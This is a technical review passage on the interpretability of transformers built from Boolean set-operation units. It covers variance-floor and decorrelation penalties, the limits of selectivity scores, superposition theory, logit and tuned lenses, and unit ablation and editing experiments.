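In a 12-layer model with Boolean heads throughout and set operations in its feed-forward layers, a crispness penalty on the feed-forward operands left only 2 percent of them selective at the end of training, and most were constant. LAMBADA perplexity was 240, compared with 153 for the same model without the penalty. The share of selective operands in attention also fell, from 27 to 20 percent. In *Legible-by-Construction*, a crispness penalty with the same weight had left 11 to 25 percent of feed-forward operands selective, so how many stay selective seems to depend on the rest of the design.

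Oskin's repair is to penalise low variance directly. For each channel he adds a term that is zero once the variance reaches 0.003 and grows as it falls below that:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{floor}} = 0.003 \cdot \operatorname{mean}_c \max\!\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{\mathrm{var}_c}{0.003}\right)$$

Under this variance floor, a constant channel gets the full penalty, while the detector that is on for 1 percent of tokens gets none. But a detector that is on for only one token in a thousand still gets two thirds of the full penalty. A minimum on the mean would have been worse, because it would push rare detectors to switch on more often. Saturated channels recover slowly, so Oskin applies the variance floor from the first training step to prevent the collapse.

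He also trained a model with the learned blend of set operation and GELU described earlier. The set operation's share of each unit starts at about 0.9, and a further penalty on the GELU share grows tenfold during training. This model has the highest readability scores of the series:

| Training | Selective feed-forward operands | Selective attention operands | LAMBADA perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
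| Crispness penalty, no floor | 2% | 20% | 240 |
| Variance floor | 25% | 45% | 144 |
| Learned blend | 78% | 50% | 143 |

Only 11 percent of the feed-forward operands in the last model were constant. It is unclear why the blend helps so much, but it may be because GELU uses the same input as operand $A$, so some gradient can still reach the weights behind $A$ when $A$'s sigmoid is flat. The 78 percent figure covers only the operands, though, and GELU still supplies part of each unit's output.

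The repair clearly worked, but it only brought perplexity back to the level of other bounded models, not that of an ordinary one. The GELU baseline in *Legible-by-Construction* had a LAMBADA perplexity of 109 after the same amount of training. Each design was run only once, which matters little for a change from 2 to 78 percent but could matter for smaller changes.

Good predictions don't guarantee readable units, either. When he applied the floor only to the feed-forward layers, 23 percent of their operands and 34 percent of those in attention were selective. When he applied it only to attention, the figures were 8 and 49 percent. Perplexity mostly recovered in both cases, even though nearly all the feed-forward operands in the second were unreadable.

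### How much the score can show

The variance floor stops raising a channel's variance at exactly the cutoff where the score starts counting the channel as selective, which is probably why many channels end up not far above it. Oskin puts the mean variance of the crisp channels at three to five times the cutoff, and warns that a small drift can change the selective count by tens of percentage points between checkpoints. He therefore reports the count only at the end of training. For his main model it seems fairly stable, since an average over three late checkpoints gives 78.7 percent. He also reports the average share of values near 0 or 1, which is steadier, at about 0.90, but can't replace the count because a channel stuck at 0 has a perfect share of 1.

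The score also has no equivalent for an ordinary unit, whose values are unbounded and so have no ends to be near. Passing the values through a sigmoid doesn't solve the problem, because the result depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Multiplying the values by 100 first would make almost any unit look crisp. So the 78 percent has no baseline for comparison, which makes it hard to know how much of the readability comes from the design.

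In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin used a different measure that works on both kinds of unit. He used a feed-forward unit's weights to predict which of 512 tokens should activate it most, then placed the tokens in real text to see which ones did. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement, the GELU model scored 59 for the eight strongest tokens and −10 for the strongest 256. The model made of set operations scored 79 and 83. But a plain sigmoid unit did about as well, scoring 78 and 82, as did softplus, a smooth function with no upper limit, which scored 80 and 82.

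On this measure, neither the logical operations nor the bound made the difference. Oskin attributes it to whether a larger input always gives a larger output. Sigmoid and softplus have this property, but GELU's output falls as its input rises toward about −0.75, and around 60 percent of the inputs in his trained baseline were below that point. The crispness penalty also mattered little here, since sigmoid models trained with and without it gave equivalent results. These findings don't contradict the selective score, because this measure tests whether the weights reveal what a unit responds to, not whether the unit switches cleanly. They do suggest that a simpler change can provide much of the gain in readability.

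The same experiments also show that a readability score can mislead. All three GELU runs that failed to converge scored higher than the five that succeeded, because a model that represents less is easier to describe. On another measure, each unit's selectivity for a single name, one collapsed model scored 16.9 times the chance level, but its 1,536 units covered only nine names between them. The selectivity score doesn't account for this repetition, so a hundred copies of one detector count as a hundred selective channels.

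The score also does not depend on which tokens switch a channel on, only on how the channel's values are distributed. Shuffling those values among the tokens at random would not change their mean, their variance or the share near 0 or 1. In one of the models from *Legible-by-Construction*, Oskin lists a selective channel that responds most strongly to "body", "mind", "love", "point" and "idea". In another model, a selective channel responds to "regardless", "going", "the" and "not". Both pass. A channel can therefore count as selective and still be thoroughly polysemantic, and Oskin could name far fewer operands than passed the test.

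## Why the inputs of a named operation still mix meanings

The design of a set-operation unit fixes how it combines A and B, but what A and B respond to depends on training. To find out, researchers usually run the model on a large amount of text, list the tokens on which a channel has its highest values, and look for something they have in common. Oskin did this for selective value channels in layer 6 of several models from *Legible-by-Construction*. About half of them read cleanly, and the rest were polysemantic. Here are some of his examples:

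| Tokens with the highest values | Oskin's reading |
|---|---|
| "businesses", "taxes", "concerns", "business" | the economy |
| "everyone", "her", "users", "politicians" | people, or plurals |
| semicolons, closing brackets, full stops, line breaks | the end of a clause |
| "Health", "military", "generals", "philosophy" | a domain or topic |
| "regardless", "going", "the", "not" | none |

The estimate of one half is informal, and some of the readings are generous. For instance, "topic" would fit almost any list of nouns. He also sampled only from models trained with a single penalty, in which more of the operands were still active.

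Some feed-forward units are clearer. In the last layer of one model, Oskin found units that respond to comparatives ("less", "more", "faster"), to negation ("not", "nothing") and to forms of "have". The unit that best shows the problem came up when he examined why a model continued "It was the best of times, it was the" with "worst". A unit in layer 11 raised the scores of "most", "greatest", "biggest" and "best", so its output clearly concerns superlatives. Its operation is "A and not B". Very common words tend to top every list, so he corrected for frequency before reading the two operands. Both responded to determiners (words like "the", "a" and "his"). The unit therefore computes "determiner and not determiner", and he doesn't claim to understand why that works.

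The label "determiner" may be too coarse. Superlatives often follow "the" or "his" but rarely follow "a". If A is on for determiners in general and B mainly for "a" and "some", then "A and not B" picks out the determiners that a superlative is likely to follow. This fits the example, where the prompt ends in "the". It is still a guess, but it would be easy to check by comparing B's values on "the" and "a".

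Two polysemantic operands can produce a monosemantic result. Suppose there are four kinds of token, and A is on for kinds 1 and 2 while B is on for kinds 1 and 3. "A and B" is then on only for kind 1, and "A and not B" only for kind 2. A reader who names A and B separately and then joins the names would miss this, so they also have to look at the tokens on which the product itself is high.

### Superposition and the penalties

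An operand is a sigmoid of a weighted sum of the stream's coordinates. The set operations don't separate the features in the stream, so where features overlap, a weighted sum will usually pick up several of them.

An operand that switches cleanly can still mix meanings, as in the earlier example of three features pointing 120° apart in two dimensions. If the operand's weights have length 1 and point directly away from feature 3, their dot products with features 1, 2 and 3 are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. If training makes the weights ten times longer, the sums become 5, 5 and −10, and the sigmoid turns them into 0.993, 0.993 and 0.00005. The operand is now almost perfectly crisp, but it still responds to both features 1 and 2, because lengthening the weights doesn't change which features are on each side of the switch.

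The sparsity and crispness penalties have the same limitation, since neither depends on which texts activate an operand. Oskin accepts that building the operation into the model does not remove the pressure towards superposition. In his models, this pressure also spreads single concepts over many units.

### Softmax linear units and what came after

Researchers had tried to design polysemantic neurons away before, with the softmax linear units mentioned in the background. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, defined the activation function as

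$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x) = x \odot \mathrm{softmax}(x)$$

An input of (4, 0, 0, 0) comes out almost unchanged, while (1, 1, 1, 1) shrinks to a quarter of its size. A feature that occupies one neuron therefore keeps most of its strength, and a feature spread evenly over many neurons loses most of it. The hope was that training would give important features their own neurons.

To test this, at each of five model sizes, evaluators looked at 60 neurons from a model with the new function and 60 from an ordinary one, without knowing which model a neuron came from. They spent a minute or two on each neuron and marked it interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80 percent of its strongest activations. In models with up to 40 layers, the new function raised the interpretable share from about 35 to 60 percent. In the largest model, with 64 layers and 50 billion parameters, it raised the share only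 from 33 to 42 percent.

On its own, the new function made the models perform like ordinary ones 30 to 50 percent smaller. Almost all of this loss disappeared when a layer normalisation step was added after the function. Elhage and colleagues came to believe that the step achieved this at least partly by scaling the suppressed features back up. The evaluators saw only strong activations, measured before the normalisation, so they would have missed features hidden in weak ones.

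Elhage and colleagues later added a note that they had become more pessimistic about the test. It considers only a neuron's strongest activations, and further experiments made them doubt that these predict whether the neuron has one meaning overall, especially in a model designed to make large activations monosemantic. Oskin's estimate that half of the channels are clearly interpretable also relies on the highest values. The problem should be smaller for a channel that actually switches between 0 and 1, since it has few weak activations that could represent other features. However, some selective channels get their variance from intermediate values, and the objection fully applies to them.

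*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes models trained so that only one neuron could be active at a time. This makes superposition impossible, because a feature can't be spread over several neurons, yet individual neurons were still polysemantic. The paper explains why with an example. Suppose a model has a single neuron that is either on or off, and the text contains four equally common features that never occur together, each of which determines a different next token.

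- If the neuron is on only for the first feature, the model predicts that case perfectly. In the other three cases it has to guess among three tokens, so its average loss is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$.
- If the neuron is on for the first two features, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and its average loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$.

The polysemantic neuron gives better predictions, and the same would be true of a bounded operand. Neither the crispness penalty nor the variance floor would help, because the penalty is zero in both cases and the variances, 0.19 and 0.25, are far above the cutoff of 0.003.

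Bricken and colleagues concluded that architectural changes could not produce a fully monosemantic language model, and turned to sparse autoencoders. The example depends on having fewer neurons than features. With four neurons for four features, each feature could have its own neuron and the loss would be zero. But text probably contains far more useful features than any layer has units, so language models probably have the same shortage.

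Other evidence suggests that ordinary neurons may be easier to interpret than this history implies. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) trained simple classifiers to detect features of the text from a limited number of neurons. Early layers represented many features through combinations of neurons, but some features in middle layers seemed to have neurons of their own. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, found that explaining a model's behaviour takes no more neurons than it would sparse-autoencoder features. About 100 neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a test of subject-verb agreement. This shows that few neurons matter for the task, but each could still respond to other things in other texts.

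### How the second operand drops out

The set operations also create a shortage of places for features that need to act alone, which Oskin uses to explain the first design's weaker grammar. Because $A \cdot B + A \cdot (1-B) = A$, a pair can write $A$ and the product $AB$, but never $B$ by itself. A feature stored in $B$ therefore has no effect unless $A$ is also on. The shortage could also make the operands more mixed, because features that need to act alone have to share fewer places.

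In return, the model gets products, but next-token prediction seems to have little use for them. Oskin measured the average operand values in the first design, which he trained without sparsity or crispness penalties:

| Layer | Mean of A | Mean of B | Mean of A·B | Set operations' share of the layer's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.286 | 0.484 | 0.134 | 42% |
| 1 | 0.032 | 0.504 | 0.017 | 31% |
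| 2 | 0.028 | 0.501 | 0.015 | 39% |
| 4 | 0.076 | 0.504 | 0.040 | 47% |
| 6 | 0.030 | 0.506 | 0.014 | 42% |
| 8 | 0.051 | 0.503 | 0.025 | 44% |
| 10 | 0.027 | 0.508 | 0.013 | 47% |
| 11 | 0.067 | 0.506 | 0.034 | 30% |

The model clearly uses the set-operation units at every depth, but Oskin concludes that only layer 0 uses them for real two-input logic, because in later layers B settles near 0.5 and the average product is much smaller.

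These averages are weaker evidence than they look, because a B that is 0 on half of the tokens and 1 on the other half would also have a mean of 0.5 and would be a very informative operand. The A·B column adds little, because in every row it is close to the product of the two columns before it (in layer 0, 0.286 × 0.484 = 0.138). The products are therefore smaller in later layers mostly because A is lower there.

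A second measurement is more convincing. Oskin measured how well B distinguishes between the tokens on which A is on. In layer 0, 257 pairs were active enough to test. B scored below 0.02 for 221 of them, meaning that it hardly changed, and above 0.10 for only eight. Layer 6 had only five active pairs, and all of them scored below 0.02. With a stricter test, he found fewer than ten true two-input units in the whole model, almost all in layer 0.

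In the clearest of these, A is on for 8.5 percent of tokens, mostly very common ones such as commas, line breaks and "the". "A and B" keeps those common tokens, while "A and not B" isolates content words that also switch A on, such as "Antonio" and "Nintendo". Another unit separates code syntax from variable names. These are real logical operations, but they make simple distinctions between kinds of token.

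Oskin also sorted the pairs in his three quantifier models by how their operands, A and B, vary. He called a pair one-operand if either operand is nearly constant. If both vary, he called the pair redundant when B follows A much more closely than operands from different pairs follow each other, and independent otherwise.

| Model | One-operand | Independent | Redundant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers that never forget | 48.6% | 50.6% | 0.9% |
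| Learned forgetting | 43.4% | 54.8% | 1.8% |
| Learned forgetting and a gate | 42.9% | 54.0% | 3.2% |

Half of the pairs are independent, yet the first design had fewer than ten true two-input units. The models differ, but the main reason is probably that being "independent" is a much weaker condition than being a true two-input unit. A pair could meet it even if B only drifts between 0.45 and 0.55, which moves "A and B" only from 0.41 to 0.50 when A is 0.9. Oskin gives the same warning. The table does show that training rarely makes the second operand a copy of the first.

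The units can do two-input logic when the task requires it. When Oskin trained the same kind of layer to decide whether a string contains an odd number of ones, the share of units doing such logic rose from 0.6 to 47.5 percent just as the network learned the task. That is an average over 15 runs, so it is one of his better-supported results. In the language model, the mean of A·B in layer 0 fell from 0.195 to 0.087 over two epochs. He interprets this as logic fading because next-token prediction doesn't reward it. That is plausible, but a falling A would produce the same trend.

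The crispness penalty changes the form of the collapse. The penalty is highest at 0.5, so an unused B tends to move to 0 or 1 instead of staying there. If B is always 1, "A and B" equals A and "A and not B" is always 0. The pair still supplies only one feature, but B now counts as constant, so the collapse is easier to notice.

The variance floor and the learned blend seem to have prevented much of this. If 78 percent of all A and B operands are selective, both operands must be selective in at least 56 percent of pairs, since the other 22 percent of operands can appear in at most 44 percent of pairs. But the floor rewards variation whether or not it helps prediction, so a selective B doesn't prove that the model needs the combination.

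### Two ways to read what a unit writes

Researchers can also name a unit by its output instead of its inputs, usually with the logit lens. This method applies the unembedding to a vector from the middle of the model as if the vector came from the last layer. It works on the whole stream or on a single component's output. Earlier, it gave sensible words for two feed-forward units in an ordinary model but nonsense for the attention heads.

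The logit lens assumes that every layer represents words in the same way as the last one. Nothing forces a model to do this, because the stream has no privileged basis, and the same feature may point in different directions at different depths. Belrose, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, therefore keep the model fixed and train a small translator for each layer. With $W_U$ for the unembedding, and a learned matrix $M_\ell$ and offset $b_\ell$ for layer $\ell$, the two methods are

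$$\text{logit lens: } W_U h_\ell \qquad\qquad \text{tuned lens: } W_U\,(M_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

On a passage that they gave to the model GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens produced nothing interpretable before layer 21, but the tuned lens did.

Oskin fitted a tuned lens to his most readable model, the one with the learned blend. In the middle layers, it raised decoding accuracy from 5–8 percent to 30–36 percent. On the "best of times" prompt, the logit lens shows words related to "worst" only in layers 9 to 11, but the tuned lens shows a feed-forward unit in layer 3 promoting "worst" and one in layer 5 promoting "opposite". He takes this as evidence that the middle layers compute the contrast before the last layers select the word.

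That comparison favours the tuned lens, because he read the logit lens only at the final position but chose the most relevant position for each tuned reading. With about a dozen positions to choose from, a related word is more likely to turn up by chance. The tuned lens is also trained, so it can pick up on correlations. If some direction in layer 3 often comes before superlatives, the lens may decode it as "worst" even though later layers do most of the computation that produces the word. Belrose and colleagues found in causal experiments that the tuned lens relies on features similar to those the model itself uses. This makes the concern less serious for the model's overall prediction, but it doesn't show what a single unit contributes.

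### How many outputs have a name

With these tools, Oskin counted how many feed-forward units in the same model promote words from a recognisable category:

| Reading | Share of units with a nameable output |
|---|---|
| Logit lens | 38.7% (7,131 of 18,432) |
| Either lens | 65.3% |
| Neither lens | about 35% |

The tuned lens helped most in the middle of the model, where the share of outputs with a name rose from 15 to 73 percent in one layer. It helped little in the last layer, where only about 10 percent of outputs had a name, because the translator there is close to the identity and the logit lens already decoded the outputs correctly. Oskin describes the last layer's units as making fine adjustments to many words at once. In attention, 18 of the 72 heads in the deeper half were clearly interpretable, and 15 of those fit one of his categories.

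There were only seven categories, so more units would probably get a name with a longer list. But a unit that can pass with either of two lenses has two chances to pass by luck. The figures are best read as a rough range.

Oskin compares the 38.7 percent with the 78 percent of operands that are selective, and concludes that only about half of what the model detects can be named. But the two percentages measure different things, because selectivity is a property of a single operand, while the lenses are applied to the output of a unit that combines two. Even if one accepts the comparison, using both lenses raises the nameable share to 65 percent, close to the 78 percent. He also states that, under the logit lens, only selective units have nameable outputs. If that holds for both lenses, the 35 percent of units without nameable outputs include 22 percent that aren't selective. The other 13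 percent would be the real cases of clean detection without a name, far fewer than the original comparison suggests.

Even when a unit's input and output are both readable, they may have different names. One quantifier unit from *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* promotes "than", so a lens would label it a "than" unit. But its average value on "than" is only 0.05, compared with 0.55 to 0.64 on "more" and "less". It detects a comparative and predicts the word that tends to follow. Similar units respond to "made" and promote "by", or respond to "turning" and promote "into". In each case, a reader who took the promoted word for the input would be wrong.

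### Is detection the clean part or the mixed part?

Oskin's papers seem to disagree about which side of a unit is easier to read. According to *Legible-by-Construction*, what a unit detects is polysemantic, while what it promotes is clean. According to *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, detection is clean and naming is the harder problem. The two statements are compatible, because they rest on different measurements:

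| Paper | Evidence about detection | Evidence about output |
|---|---|---|
| *Legible-by-Construction* | The tokens that switch a unit on are often unrelated | The main units behind "worst" promote words from clear categories |
| *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* | 78% of operands vary and are usually close to 0 or 1 | 39 to 65% of all units promote words from a clear category |

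An operand that switches cleanly between 0 and 1 on unrelated tokens counts as mixed by the first paper's standard but clean by the second's. The results for outputs differ mainly because the papers examined different sets of units. The first paper examined the units that contributed most to "worst", which are likely to promote words like "worst" almost by definition. Even so, two of the six largest contributors ranked "worst" below 1,000th place. The second paper counted every unit, including many in the middle layers whose outputs feed later layers and may never correspond to a word.

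The second paper's figures are more representative, but its use of "clean" does not indicate whether an operand has one meaning. The best figure on that question in either paper is still the informal estimate of one half, from value channels in a single layer.

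## Why one concept spreads over many units

A simple way to test a named unit is to remove it by setting its output to zero. If the model depends on what the unit detects, its predictions should get worse. Oskin did this to the intersection units, which compute "A and B", in his most readable model, which uses the learned blend. Removing a single unit typically barely changed the loss, but removing all of them, in every layer, raised it by 0.65 nats. Because the loss is the natural logarithm of perplexity, this multiplies perplexity by $e^{0.65}$, or about 1.9.

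Part of the gap exists because the model has thousands of these units. If they shared 0.65 nats equally, each would account for less than a thousandth of a nat. The "almost nothing" is also a median, so a few units may matter more.

Other components also compensate for a missing one. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin removed the largest contributors to a prediction from an ordinary GELU model. The predicted token's logit fell by only 42 to 50 percent of the sum of those contributions, because the remaining components read the changed stream and computed something different. He also searched for small sets of components that could produce a prediction with everything else at that position set to zero. When he ran the search from two starting points, a fifth of the resulting pairs of sets shared no components. A component can therefore contribute substantially to a prediction and still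 look unimportant when it is the only one removed.

### Copies or a distributed code

Two arrangements of the intersection units would fit the result, since removing one unit would do little harm in either. Many units could be copies of one detector, so the others would still detect the concept if one were removed. Or the concept could be stored as a distributed code, a pattern across many units that no single unit reproduces.

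To tell the two apart, Oskin counts the directions in which the units write. Suppose 100 units are copies, with the same activation $a(t)$ on token $t$ but different output columns $c_u$. Together they add

$$\sum_{u=1}^{100} a(t)\,c_u = a(t)\sum_{u=1}^{100} c_u$$

This always points along the same line, however many copies there are. If the 100 activations vary independently, the sum can vary along as many as 100 directions. The number of directions is the rank, and the test for each layer goes like this:

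1. Record the vector that the layer's intersection units together add to the stream at each token.
2. Set this contribution to zero and measure how much the loss rises.
3. Approximate the recorded vectors with only $r$ directions, add the approximation back, and measure how much of the rise disappears.
4. Repeat with larger values of $r$.

In the results below, an operator is one of the distinct functions that the intersection units of a layer compute.

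| | Layer 0 | Layers 9 and 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Rank needed to restore the effect | 4 (restores 95%) | about 256 |
| Units behind each operator | about 180 copies | 15 to 40 in combination |
| Correlation between an operator and its best single unit | above 0.9 | 0.4 to 0.7 |

The rank climbs steadily with depth. Layer 0 clearly contains a few detectors copied many times, but the evidence for a distributed code in the deep layers is less direct. High rank shows that a layer computes many different things, but a layer with 256 monosemantic units, each with its own output column, would also need rank 256. Only the correlations suggest that each of these things is spread over several units.

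Those correlations depend on which directions are chosen. If two monosemantic units vary independently and by the same amount, their sum and difference describe the layer's activity just as well as the units do, but each has a correlation of only about 0.71 (in absolute value) with either unit. An analyst who happened to choose the sum and difference would conclude that no single unit reproduces them.

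### The largest signal does little

In every layer, one direction accounts for 74 to 90 percent of the variance in the intersection units' activity, and a single unit reproduces it perfectly. At layer 10, restoring this direction alone recovers 3.7 percent of the lost performance. A high-variance signal affects the prediction only if later layers use it, and here they seem to use it very little.

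This is a problem for anyone who looks for important units by how active they are. Oskin's first attempts to interpret the deep units that way found only this one direction, which had no clear meaning. The approximations also seem to add directions in order of variance, since the first one they add is the dominant direction. If so, a direction that matters a lot but varies little is added late, so 256 is an upper limit on how many directions matter.

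All of these figures come from one training run, and some of the GELU baselines failed in training. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) describes one failure in which the early layers' stream collapsed to between one and five effective dimensions. The readable model predicts text too well to have failed in that way, but more runs are needed to know whether a rank of 4 at layer 0 is typical.

### Newlines on one unit, clause boundaries on 21

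Some features have their own unit. Oskin labeled tokens with five surface categories and compared the best single intersection unit in layer 10 with the best weighted combination of all the intersection units in that layer. The score is the probability that a random token from the category gets a higher value than a random token from outside it, so 0.5 is chance.

| Category | All units combined | Best single unit |
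|---|---|---|
| Newline | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Digit | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Punctuation | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Start of a word | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Capitalized word | 0.82 | 0.75 |

He concludes that features of this kind sit on single units. That is convincing for newlines and digits. For capitalized words, one unit does nearly as well as the whole layer, but neither does very well. A unit with a high score isn't necessarily monosemantic, because it could also respond to a few other things.

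The operators that spread over many units are more abstract, and what they write doesn't correspond to any vocabulary word. The clearest one responds to clause and sentence boundaries, including "But", "If", "When" and the punctuation around reported speech. It involves 21 units, none of which reproduces it alone, and has a small but real effect on the loss. It is the best evidence for a distributed code, since an arbitrary mixture of unrelated units would probably not have such a recognizable meaning.

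However, Oskin started from labels to find the surface features and from directions in the layer's activity to find the abstract ones, so the two groups did not go through the same test. A fairer comparison would also label clause boundaries by hand and look for the single unit that best tracks them.

### How many conjunctions can share a few units

The theory of computation in superposition offers one possible explanation for why training would spread a conjunction over several units when the design provides a unit for "A and B". The theory deals with layers that compute more functions than they have units. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) considers a layer that has to compute "x and y" for every pair of features. A single ReLU unit can handle one pair, since $\mathrm{ReLU}(x + y - 1)$ is 1 if both features are 1 and 0 otherwise.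 But 1,000 features form 499,500 pairs, so the layer would need 499,500 units to compute them this way.

Their alternative connects each unit to a random subset of the features and subtracts 1 as before. The unit is then on whenever at least two features in its subset are present. To find out whether a particular pair is present, a later layer averages the units whose subsets contain both features. Suppose six units have both "plural" and "person" in their subsets:

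| Features present | Outputs of the six units | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Plural and person | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| Plural only | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Plural and a third feature that one of the six also reads | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.17 |

If one of the six units is missing, the first reading drops from 1 to 0.83, which is still easy to tell from 0.17. A unit that reads ten features takes part in 45 pairs, so removing it weakens 45 conjunctions slightly and destroys none of them. The removal experiment showed the same pattern. Each unit is also highly polysemantic, even though the layer computes logical functions with only a small error.

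The scheme works only if few features are present at once. Otherwise most units would be on most of the time and the averages would mean little. Even with sparse features, the savings are limited. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves that computing $m$ conjunctions, with both inputs and outputs in superposition, takes at least on the order of $\sqrt{m \log m}$ units, and gives a construction that comes close. So $n$ units can compute at most about $n^2/\log n$ features, up to a constant factor, whereas the number they can store grows exponentially with $n$.

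The small errors would build up over many layers, so Hänni and colleagues add layers that correct them. If real models also correct errors, they should treat feature directions differently from arbitrary ones. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) shifted the activations of language models and measured how the output changed. They found the predicted difference for directions taken from sparse autoencoders and from contrasting texts, but not for random directions or the directions in which activations vary most.

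### Does training find such solutions?

Researchers have struggled to establish whether training produces computation in superposition, even in tiny networks. One well-known toy model seemed to compute 100 functions with 50 units. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas-Medina et al., 2026) traced this result to a flaw in the setup, which mixed other inputs into the target values. Without the mixing, the network did no better than one that computes 50 functions and ignores the rest.

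In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then trained a corrected version to minimise the fourth power of the error instead of its square. The fourth power gives large errors much more weight, so ignoring half of the functions greatly increases the loss. The network learned all 100 about equally well. Each feature used 5 to 7 units, and each unit served 10 to 12 features. When they moved the activation values of one feature onto the units of another, the output always switched to the second feature, so the set of active units identifies the feature. With squared error, the same network still computed half of the functions and ignored the others. Spreading therefore depends on the training loss as well as on the shortage of units. Language models minimise neither of these errors.

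Conjunctions also spread over many neurons in a toy model trained on pairs. *Compressed Computation* (2025) describes a circuit that approximates each "and" with a weighted combination of these neurons. Freezing the first layer at random values led to a similar pattern. This agrees with a proof by Hänni and colleagues that all the pairs can be read from a wide enough layer with random weights. They conclude that researchers may be able to detect a concept in a layer's activity even if the model doesn't use it.

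Layers 9 and 10 of Oskin's model fit the theory fairly well. Its units multiply their operands, so they don't need a ReLU to approximate "and", but there are probably still more useful conjunctions than units. The fit doesn't prove that the model uses the theory's mechanism. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) shows that several mechanisms can handle many more features than a layer has dimensions, so counting dimensions is not enough to identify which one the model uses.

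Saving units can't explain layer 0, which has about 180 copies of each operator. One possible cause of the copying is the variance floor, which penalises an operand that stays constant. If layer 0 has more units than it needs, a spare unit can easily avoid the penalty by copying a useful one. Counting the copies in a model trained without the floor would test this guess.

### A penalty on operands that vary together

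If copies are the problem, training can discourage them directly. Oskin added a decorrelation penalty to the training of his readable model. For the operands in a layer, with values $v_i$ and standard deviations $s_i$, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dec}} = \lambda \cdot \operatorname{mean}_{i \neq j}\, R_{ij}^2 \quad \text{with} \quad R_{ij} = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(v_i, v_j)}{s_i\, s_j}$$

$R_{ij}$ is the correlation between two operands over the tokens in a batch. It is 1 for exact copies and 0 for operands that vary independently. The penalty averages $R_{ij}^2$ over all pairs, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. Rescaling an operand by a constant leaves the correlation unchanged, so training can't lower the penalty by shrinking the values.

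The penalty also discourages reuse. If a "royalty" feature helps predict both "king" and "queen", the units that depend on it tend to be active together. Oskin therefore measured fan-out and fan-in. Fan-out is the number of later units that take a given concept as input. Fan-in is the number of separate inputs, such as tokens, earlier concepts and attention outputs, needed to reconstruct what a unit responds to.

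| Penalty strength | Mean correlation (absolute) | Fan-in | Fan-out | Selective operands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.51 | 2.2 | 20.8 | 78.7% |
| 0.001 | 0.11 | 1.2 | 7.6 | 71.2% |
| 0.003 | 0.09 | 1.2 | 7.7 | 70.3% |
| 0.03 | 0.05 | 5.1 | 4.1 | 63.4% |
| 0.3 | 0.03 | 9.4 | 2.7 | 51.6% |
| 1 | 0.016 | 14.9 | 1.4 | 62.2% |

At the strongest penalty setting, the average concept has 1.4 readers instead of about 21, and the average unit needs 15 inputs instead of 2. The most widely read concept has 46 readers, down from about 1,200. Prediction quality didn't suffer: LAMBADA accuracy was 0.239, compared with 0.232 without the penalty. Each row is again a single run, but the trend across the six settings is more reliable than any single result.

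Oskin concentrates on the strongest penalty, but the weakest is at least as interesting. It already removes most of the correlation and nearly two thirds of the readers, and it simplifies the inputs to each unit. Fan-in rises only at stronger penalties, perhaps because the easily removed duplicates are gone by then and training has to break up useful connections. Many of the original readers were near-copies of each other, so some of the fall in fan-out comes from removing duplicates rather than from fewer distinct computations using the concept.

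### From 562 units to one

The penalty's main benefit is for editing. To make a unit promote a certain word, Oskin adds the word's embedding to the unit's output column. He measures side effects by how much the model's predictions change at positions where the unit is inactive, which ideally would be zero. Without the penalty, changing a concept meant editing a group of units that were active together (median size 562), and the side effects grew from 0.002 to 0.014 nats as the edit got stronger. With the strongest penalty, he edited a single unit, and the side effects stayed near 0.0001 nats.

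The fall from 562 units to one is partly built into the comparison, because he defined the group as units that are active together, and the penalty discourages units from being active together. He also describes the outcome in two ways that are hard to reconcile. When discussing edits, he says the concept is now on one unit, but later he says the penalty spreads each concept wider. Both can be true if the first describes where one edits the output and the second describes the inputs, which now come from more places. Running the restoration test again on the decorrelated model would show whether each of its concepts is really on a single unit.

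The penalty removes the bad places to edit, some of which had side effects of up to 0.1 nats, but it doesn't improve the best ones. In the original model, the units that switched most cleanly had median side effects of about 0.00005 nats when edited one at a time. The decorrelated units cluster around 0.0005, ten times higher.

### Uncorrelated units can still mix meanings

In Oskin's models, the share of selective operands fell from 78 to 62 percent with a decorrelation penalty. Most values stayed close to 0 or 1, but more operands varied too little to count as selective. Researchers have hoped that decorrelation would make features more monosemantic. *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?* (2024) treats low correlation between features as a proxy for monosemanticity and proposes a similar penalty for models learning from human preferences.

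This doesn't show that the units became more polysemantic, because the selective score doesn't measure what a unit responds to. The higher fan-in doesn't show this either. One decorrelated unit draws on about 15 inputs, but they all concern degree, as in "how much" or "how far", which is arguably one concept.

There is a more basic reason to doubt that decorrelation produces monosemantic units. Take four equally common kinds of token that never overlap, and compare two pairs of operands:

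| Operands | Each is on for | Both are on for | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A for kinds 1 and 2, B for kinds 1 and 3 | 50% of tokens | 25% | 0 |
| A for kind 1, B for kind 2 | 25% of tokens | 0% | −0.33 |

The penalty applies only to the second pair, even though that pair is monosemantic and the first is polysemantic. The effect is much smaller for rare features. Two features that never occur together and each appear on 1 percent of tokens have a correlation of only −0.01. But many features of text occur together. Separate, accurate detectors for "number" and "year" would be correlated because every year is a number, so the penalty would push training to change at least one of them.

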